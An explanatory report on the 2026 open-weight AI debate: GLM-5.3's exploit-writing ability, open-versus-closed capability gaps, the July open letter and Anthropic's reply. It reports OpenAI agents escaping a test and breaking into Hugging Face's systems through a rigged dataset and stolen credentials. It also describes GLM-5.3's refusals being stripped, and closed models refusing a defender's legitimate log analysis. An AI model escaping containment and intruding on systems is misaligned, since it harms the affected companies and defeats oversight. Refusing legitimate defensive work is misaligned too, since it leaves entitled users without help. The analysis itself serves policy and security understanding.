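Some attempts to build safeguards that survive a download have had discouraging results. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained their models on false information about biological threats, but this often made the filtered models better at the test questions. They suspect that even false biology helped the models guess.

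Developers could learn more from a staged release than OpenAI did with GPT-2 if they split the model, publishing most of it and running the rest on their own computers. They could then watch how people used the full-strength version before deciding whether to publish everything. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model, but nobody knows how hard this would be for a large one. Encrypting the whole model is further off, since current methods work only on models with up to tens of millions of parameters.

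Tracing could help investigators discover which model an attacker had used, though it would not prevent the attack. In arguing for waiting, Alexander assumes that investigators could make this identification. Currently, common alterations such as fine-tuning or merging two models can erase the identifying marks.

Developers have little commercial reason to solve these problems, because the work is expensive and people can undo any safeguard with enough effort. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. For six families, the developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, though some meant data for later safety training rather than filtering the original data. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against hostile fine-tuning, and no developer mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some may have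 done more than they reported. One careful developer cannot achieve much alone, however. If it removes dangerous biological knowledge from its model and a competitor releases an equally capable model without removing it, anyone who wants that knowledge can download the competitor's model.

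## GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and the spread of hacking ability to open weights

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the best open-weight model at the time, both overall and at hacking. In mid-August Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Researchers had found very few ways to limit this ability in a downloadable model. The practical question was how long defenders would have between a closed model gaining a hacking skill and anyone being able to download a model with the same skill.

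### The two-week delay

GLM-5.3 uses the same 753-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from further training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. The model also got much better at writing exploits, which are working methods of using those flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model's score on ExploitBench, which measures this skill, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Z.ai wrote in the model's documentation, which noze reproduces, that the ability "developed faster than we expected".

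Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to do long programming jobs, which would tend to correct the poor persistence and clumsy tool use that had limited gpt-oss's hacking. It also trained the model on security tasks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain in hacking ability came from better programming alone.

During the delay, selected security partners tested the model, and Z.ai sold access to it through its own service. Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after publication. It then released them under a licence with an added condition for large firms that sell access.

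Two weeks is enough time to fix some of the flaws that the partners found, but not to invent a safeguard that still works after people download the weights, and Z.ai had no such safeguard to apply. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and a few weeks earlier OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. But his warning was about how far open models were behind the best, which government testers had been trying to measure.

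### How to measure a gap in months

Evaluators measure the capability gap by giving an open-weight model a set of tasks, finding the earliest leading closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between their releases. On CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026, so the gap was four months. Across all of CAISI's tests, it was closer to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the gap was six months.

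In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of hacking test. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need more than ten years' experience in security. It also ran simulated attacks on computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

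| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Tester | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | CAISI (2026) | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | AISI | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several tests combined | CAISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 |
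| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | AISI | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests combined | CAISI, reported by Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* | About 4 |

The British and American testers agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Results vary mostly by the kind of task. Both open models came closest to the closed ones on short, well-defined problems and were further behind on a long attack, in which a model has to keep a plan going for many steps. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may get stuck either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job. Its headline estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well but slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on "The Last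 Ones" than a second-tier Claude model released seven months earlier.

Public tests can also make a model look closer to the frontier than it is, since its developer may have trained it on the questions or very similar ones. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The two were closer on a well-known public test, at 75.3 and 87.1. AISI's results may err in the other direction, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

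The measured gap also depends on which release dates and closed models are used. UK AISI and CAISI give 16 July as the release date of Kimi K3, but Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Eleven days is a noticeable part of a four-month gap. Some closed models are available only to vetted customers, and counting them as part of the frontier usually makes the gap longer. CAISI counted them when it assessed GLM-5.3. Mozilla's estimate of about four months for open models in general therefore doesn't really conflict with CAISI's six or eight months, though it is at the short end of the range.

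AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed to four months, from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. That trend comes from a small number of models, and AISI had not published the earlier tests. It also covers only abilities that closed models had reached by February 2026. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The four-month gap does not establish how long an open model will take to repeat those jumps.

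AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, though Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. It never achieved full control of the target on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did on 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took the ExploitBench result as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. That was a fair reading for Kimi K3, but it soon stopped being true of GLM-5.3.

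### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Instead, it offered the model for defensive use through Project Glasswing, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models, and wanted people who maintain important software to have Mythos before criminals had anything like it.

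On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". They had tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, a model receives a faulty copy of V8 and the later fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

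On an internal Anthropic test of taking control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model failed every time. Even a low success rate can be enough, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of working, 20 attempts would give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts are not independent, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, so the chance for a particular target could be higher than that or close to zero.

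Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws that nobody had reported. Kumari writes that in one day-long session, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, the model found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers told the browser's maintainer. The team also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. The unaltered model refused openly malicious requests, but simple methods often got round the refusals. Within days of the release, several people had published versions with most of the refusals removed.

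Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding too, since GLM-5.3 is a free competitor and Anthropic is preparing to go public. It also chose the tests and ran them on its own model. But CAISI reached similar conclusions in its own assessment, published on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. CAISI's estimate of a four-month gap is consistent with Anthropic's comparison, because Mythos Preview appeared in about mid-April, four months before GLM-5.3 was announced.

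Z.ai's own figures are also consistent with it. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards a full exploit, Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4 per cent, and CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent in July. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test slightly differently (CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent and Z.ai gave it 24.4), but Z.ai had no reason to help Anthropic make its case. None of this independently confirms the exact result of 50 against 56, or what Anthropic's researchers found in their own sessions.

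GLM-5.3 matched a closed model from April, but by August the closed models were better. In Z.ai's comparison, Claude Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5. The gap was wider on long attacks. The security firm Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

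Irregular also examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 on a test of finding vulnerabilities in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of them, the model had relied partly on code it remembered from training, as Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports. This is a reason to distrust some of the high scores, because a model that remembers the corrected version of a program can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, which doesn't work for a flaw nobody has corrected. Memory may also have inflated GLM-5.3's best result, 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, since that test also involves known vulnerabilities. The result was slightly ahead of every American model's, but memory may have inflated those scores too. This objection applies much less to the previously unknown browser flaws that Anthropic reported.

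### What a few months buy defenders

Fasano and colleagues say that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it and published a fix, and the people who run the software have installed it.

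The value of the head start therefore depends on how long those steps take. Suppose maintainers need six weeks to confirm and correct a flaw, and a hospital needs another eight to install the correction. The hospital will be protected in time only from flaws that defenders find in the first six of the 20 weeks. If Z.ai had published the weights on the day it announced the model, defenders would have had only four useful weeks, so on these assumptions even a two-week delay helped considerably. But if the hospital could install corrections in two weeks instead of eight, defenders would have had 12 useful weeks. Faster patching would have added six weeks, three times as many as Z.ai's delay did, and it would help again with the next model.

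Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests this situation by giving the model the patch along with the faulty program. Anthropic tried a more realistic version with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. A researcher supplied public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined them into a working exploit. The work took eight hours, required 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Chmura had predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase. An organisation that installs patches late may therefore be in more danger, at least for a while, after defenders find and publish 10,000 flaws than it was before.

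That is a reason to install fixes quickly, not to leave flaws alone, because attackers would have found many of them anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. If so, the head start was worth somewhat less than the figure of 10,000 suggests, because some of those bugs could be found without early access, and attackers did not have to wait for GLM-5.3 to find them.

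The benefit was also uneven. Glasswing gave Anthropic's chosen partners a head start, while a small company outside the programme had to wait for its suppliers to send patches. Open weights can help people without such access. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Those safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Trusted access is meant to solve this problem, but it helps only people the developer already trusts when an emergency begins.

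NTIA had hoped in 2024 that the period before an open model caught up would be a "policymaking runway". Four or five months is enough time to repair a lot of software, but very little time to pass a law. Lawfare published an argument that governments should prepare for everyone to have a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, and that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". The advice to tighten security is sound either way. But defenders can do more with a longer gap, so even people who accept that the models will spread have a reason to want a delay.

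### Whether monitoring deterred attackers

A head start matters less if attackers could already use the closed models. About a week after GLM-5.2 came out, Joshua Saxe, who writes about security and AI, argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that they could, but that they risked exposing their operations. Saxe describes attackers who set up fake accounts and coax a closed model into helping them, while the company keeps a record of everything they type. If the company discovers them months later, investigators can read their methods, aims and targets. Saxe thought this risk had been "costly enough" to help keep attackers from making much use of AI agents since late 2025.

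He thought GLM-5.2 removed the risk. It was the first open-weight model widely considered capable of long, independent work, and its refusals would be trivial to remove. Somebody could run it privately on eight H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere". He expected an underground market in hosting such models, like the existing markets in stolen passwords and malware.

This argument relies more on records than on refusals, because an attacker leaves evidence with the company even if every safeguard on a closed model fails. But Saxe inferred the deterrent effect mainly from how little attackers seemed to use AI, which could have other causes. Attackers may have had methods that already worked well enough, or may not yet have built good tools around the models. He also cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies who used Claude to run attacks. Those attackers were evidently not deterred, although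 they are known only because of the records.

One of Saxe's readers was surprised that malicious users had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, which were already strong. These open models were released about two months before GLM-5.2 and should have attracted such users if fear of monitoring had been the main obstacle. The reader suggested that large models are difficult to run, and that attackers who rent access from a hosting company can be monitored again.

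Tom's Hardware made a related objection to Anthropic's alarm in September, arguing that running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. At one byte per weight, the model needs about 750 gigabytes of memory just to load. Eight H200 chips have about 1.1 terabytes in total, so the model could run in Saxe's warehouse but not on the hardware a teenager would have at home. Attackers also need software that lets the model run commands, remember what it has tried and carry on for hours. In the simulated network attacks, AISI gave the models a foothold inside the network and left out active defenders, so attacking a real company would take more work.

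These obstacles will stop some amateurs, but they are much weaker against governments and against criminal gangs that already spend money on attacks. Once a machine is available, running a model on it is cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. The Flash version of GLM-5.3 produced the $20 exploit with fewer than half as many parameters as the full model. The need for computing power usefully limits how many people can attack at once and how often, but it does not provide the record that a closed service would have kept. A company that rents out bare machines may know who paid for them without ever seeing what the model was asked to do.

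Saxe wanted defenders to adopt the best AI as fast as possible, even if attackers sometimes gained access to closed models too. He thought it perverse to withhold Mythos from most defenders while attackers could download GLM-5.2, but he did not want to ban open weights. His argument about records does not fully support this conclusion. If monitoring deters attackers, companies could sell strong closed models fairly widely and still discourage misuse, but publishing equally strong weights would remove that deterrent. Saxe mentions this drawback and then treats it as something nobody can prevent.

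### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is much less public evidence about real attacks than about simulated ones. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Saxe had predicted this sort of attack two months earlier. But an "agent" is a model together with the software that lets it act, and the software can be open source while the model is closed. Axios did not name the model or say how much damage the attackers did, so the case is weak evidence that downloadable weights made the attack possible.

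The break-in at Hugging Face is much better documented. The agents responsible were running on OpenAI's closed models, and no criminal was directing them. The incident shows that AI agents can break into a real company's systems, which a simulation without active defenders cannot establish, but it does not show that criminals are doing the same with open weights.

There may be few confirmed cases because attackers have little use for these models, because Z.ai's newest weights have not been out long enough, or because attackers are using the models carefully. Careful use could be hard to confirm, since investigators who suspect a downloaded model may have only the damaged computers to study.

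## The July 2026 open letter and Anthropic's reply

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The launch set off an argument about open weights before anyone outside Moonshot could download the model. Over the next eleven days, American officials discussed restricting Chinese models, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter defending open weights. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). The same day, Dario Amodei explained where Anthropic disagreed with the letter.

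### Measures against Chinese models

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, although British and American government testers found it much weaker at hacking. In public, officials complained mostly about theft. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but objected to covert distillation on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

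Some officials had wanted restrictions since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from that year. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have required Americans to get a licence to access their models. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared the plans would stifle innovation stopped them, but Kimi K3 revived the idea of restrictions. By late July officials were also discussing whether to ban American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

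The government could also discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had become a strategist at OpenAI, described creating "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Such pressure might lead a bank or hospital to stop using Kimi K3, but it would not stop a criminal from using it.

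### The letter

On 22 July more than 200 startups wrote to Kratsios and the Commerce Secretary to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The better-known letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft led the effort, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

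Reports give different numbers of signatories mainly because organisations kept joining. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. PPC Land counted 77 names, and by 2 August Willison counted 235. On 3 August, Microsoft (2026), which hosts a copy of the letter, counted more than 270, still without Anthropic.

The signatories asked American policymakers to:

- expand access to computing power for startups and researchers;
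- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas;
- deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures, without sweeping limits on distillation.

The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they did not mention Kimi K3 or China, promise to publish any weights, or explain what evidence would make a restriction no longer premature. The last omission made the letter easy to sign, because a company that expected open models to become too dangerous in two years could agree with it, and so could one that never wanted any limits.

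### Whether openness produces better safeguards

The signatories argued that publishing weights lets many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They compared this with open-source software, where they thought transparency had proved more secure than secrecy. Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement that open weights do not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He was answering a somewhat stronger claim than the signatories', since they wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

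Access to weights has clearly helped researchers find problems. Outsiders had Llama 2's weights, so they were able to discover how cheaply they could remove its refusals. Fixing problems is harder because corrections don't reach every downloaded copy. Seger and colleagues had raised this objection to the software comparison in 2023, and the signatories did not answer it.

Some people who work on the technical problem still supported the letter. EleutherAI, whose researchers had helped test models trained without text about dangerous biology, signed it. But that work is better evidence for open research than for publishing the strongest models, because the teams that developed data filtering and removable modules trained fairly small models of their own and did not need anyone to release a frontier model first.

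### Software and pandemics

The signatories' main security argument was that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attacks. Amodei doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The offence-defence balance, meaning which side a capability helps more once many people have it, depends a great deal on how long a defence takes to build and distribute.

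Software is the more favourable case for openness. If a model can find a flaw in a web browser, a defender with the same model can find it too, and the browser's maintainer can sometimes publish a correction within days. Copying the correction is almost free, and many computers install it automatically, which permanently protects them from that flaw. Some computers get corrections months late or never, so attackers still benefit, but a defender who acts quickly can remove much of that benefit.

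Pandemics are different because a defence has to reach people's bodies. Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid companies to manufacture covid vaccines before their trials had finished. A better model could speed up vaccine design, but that was already the quickest step. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the first covid vaccine in December, and manufacturers then needed many more months to make enough doses.

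The delay matters because infections can grow exponentially. If 100 people have a new virus and cases double every five days, they will double 20 times in 100 days and, without other measures, reach about 100 million. A vaccine that arrived in 100 days, more than three times as fast as the first covid vaccine, would still be too late for those people.

Other defences against a pandemic include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and detecting outbreaks early. Most of them do not require public access to a strong model's weights. Biology is therefore a serious problem for the signatories' argument, because they defended open weights in general but discussed attackers and defenders only in cybersecurity.

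Amodei's argument has a gap too, because it depends on models becoming able to give an attacker that much help. The 2025 laboratory trial was too small to establish or rule out even a modest effect on novices. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but officials would have to estimate separately how fast a country can vaccinate its population. A model that is tolerable in a well-prepared country might be dangerous elsewhere.

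### The investigation at Hugging Face

The signatories had a recent example of defenders who needed an open model. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of its servers. They also collected login credentials and exploited ordinary configuration mistakes to reach the main database. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, and its security team had to work out what the agents had done.

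The team first sent its logs to leading closed models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had not named the provider, though *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

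This is good evidence that a downloadable model can help a defender in an emergency when closed services refuse to, but weaker evidence that defenders need a model as capable as the attacker's. The team needed a model that would not refuse the work. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs, even though it was about four months behind the leading closed models at hacking.

Trusted access could meet that need, but if even Hugging Face's team was blocked, a small hospital could hardly count on having an exemption ready. An open model also let the team analyse its credentials and logs without sending them to another company. But attackers can also use a model that reads malicious code for investigators, and one successful investigation cannot establish which group benefits more overall. Hugging Face had an interest in publicising the case because its business is sharing models, though that does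 not make its account of the refusals less credible.

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, thought the case showed that American companies should refuse fewer requests. He wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also cited one developer's unverified claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Loosening the refusals would help some attackers as well as defenders, but it would still be less permissive than publishing the weights, since a closed service keeps records.

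### The suspension of Fable 5

The signatories also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Anthropic's customers had experienced such a failure six weeks earlier, when the June export order barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and the company responded by cutting off everyone. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls between Amodei and officials on the day of the order.

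Ball criticised the government's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use" in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Foreign customers now had to allow for another sudden government order, and Chinese models were cheap and readily available. Later that month, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that experts thought such erratic decisions were undermining the government's campaign to export American AI.

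Amodei agreed that open weights give customers greater control, but he did not address the argument about single points of failure, one of the letter's best. A business can protect itself against one company failing or raising its prices by keeping contracts with several closed suppliers. This gives less protection to a foreign business whose suppliers are all American, because one government can give orders to all of them. The June order could not have reached a copy of GLM-5.2 on a server in Paris.

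Open weights offer less protection to a company inside the country that issues the order. The government that had interrupted access to Fable 5 was considering measures that would have pushed American companies to stop using Kimi K3. Their downloaded copies would have kept working, but a bank, for example, might have had to stop using them to comply with the law. The permanence of downloaded weights would therefore have been most useful to people willing to break the law.

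### Competition

The signatories argued that open weights create rivalry among developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Amodei accepted this "at least for some use cases". Prices are the clearest evidence, as American businesses were turning to Chinese models largely because they were cheaper, which put pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. The signatories also hoped that competition would stop a few companies from keeping the gains of AI. Their concern was a milder version of the fear of concentrated power that Howard had raised in 2023.

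However, few organisations can afford to train a model like Kimi K3, so the competition depends on a small number of developers, many of them Chinese, continuing to give away models that are very expensive to train. The letter's requests for public spending on computing power and shared training resources would help reduce this dependence, but little of the argument was about them.

### What Amodei asked for

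Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help against either of the dangers he feared most.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and never publish it, so open weights have little to do with this danger. His secondary fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning they might pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights might well make these dangers worse, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely to launch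 such attacks.

Amodei asked for tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His position on distillation was close to that of the signatories, who also wanted targeted measures against unlawful copying. According to PPC Land, he wrote in a footnote that Anthropic bans the accounts it catches, but often identifies them only after they have copied a great deal, and that their operators use large numbers of fake accounts. He argued that no company could solve this alone.

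The request for testing is the part of his position that could restrict open weights. He did not specify what should happen to a model that fails. As under SB 1047, a developer could probably still offer a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses through a monitored service, but an accurate test of what users could do with the weights would probably count against publishing them. A rule that applied equally to open and closed models could therefore prevent the publication of some of the strongest open models without affecting weaker ones. That is much narrower than a ban on open weights, but supporters of open weights were right to notice the limit.

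### Who stood to gain

Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that these laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a cheap rival could lower what investors would pay for them.

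Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". His denial and the newspaper's report can both be true, because he denied seeking a general ban on open weights, while the report concerned restrictions on Chinese developers. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List for distillation, for example, would punish a company accused of copying Anthropic's model and also remove a competitor. But he publicly opposed the ban on business use that would have helped Anthropic most directly, and the testing he wanted would apply to Anthropic's own models.

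The signatories had commercial interests at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that companies use to run open models, and the export controls Amodei wanted would reduce its sales in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, became the public face of the letter and said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Dell sells servers that can run them. Startups can build products cheaply with open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

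Commercial interest only partly explains who signed the letter. When it first appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and would gain most from a crackdown. Two of the three signed within days. Both also publish some open models, so their interests may have been mixed, or they may have signed because the letter committed them to nothing. OpenAI told the New York Times that open and closed models both had a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework.

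After the outcry, the administration set aside the harsher measures for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive. Its AI framework did not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it was poorly suited to dealing with Chinese laboratories, and the administration had not yet decided what to do about them.

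## The renewed case for limiting release and the proposals for graded release

Amodei's request for mandatory testing left open what should happen to a model that fails. Several people and organisations concerned with AI safety have proposed options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them, such as giving the weights only to approved researchers, or letting defenders use the model for a few months before anyone can download it.

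### The argument

Several people have renewed the case for limits, each emphasising different parts of it. In his late 2025 talk, Casper told other safety researchers that 2026 would be a big year for open-weight models and their risks, and that their community might need to "step up". *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the danger for readers who work on policy against biological weapons. The think tank CFG has done the most to work out a remedy.

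The argument for limiting release is that open models match closed ones within months, so they will soon have the dangerous abilities that the best closed models already have. Most of AI companies' planned safeguards against these abilities work only while attackers lack the weights. Nobody can recall weights after release, so any decision to withhold them has to be made beforehand. Limits need not apply to every model or every user, so society could keep most of the benefits of openness. On this view, developers should publish the weights of the most capable models only when somebody can show that doing so is safe enough.

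None of these sources proposes a ban on open weights. Casper said it was hard to overstate how much good open models do, because they spread power and make a lot of safety research possible. CFG argues that limits would protect openness, since one serious case of misuse could turn the public against open models altogether. Scott Alexander expects much the same reaction but would rather wait for it than limit release beforehand.

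### How well the premises hold up

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Government testers put the gap in hacking at four to seven months in 2026, which strengthens the premise of a short lag for hacking. But the testers could compare open models only with closed models they had access to. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the companies' internal models are far ahead at AI research and that this gap is probably widening. danielms discloses working at a company that serves open models. If danielms is right, the companies may have much stronger models to defend with, but an attacker still needs only a model that is good enough for the attack.

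The evidence of danger has grown most for hacking, where AI agents have broken into a real company and GLM-5.3 has built working exploits. The evidence is less clear for biology. *Beyond the Binary* compares two American reports from 2025. The National Academies studied specialised tools that design biological molecules and found that they could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND studied general models and warned that these models were quickly approaching expert performance. Both concluded that making a biological weapon with AI still took considerable expertise.

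Opponents of limits can fairly object that there are very few confirmed attacks with downloaded models. CFG argues in response that the absence of a catastrophe is not evidence of safety, which slightly overstates the case. Years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the models people have had for all that time are safe, but very little evidence about a model released last month.

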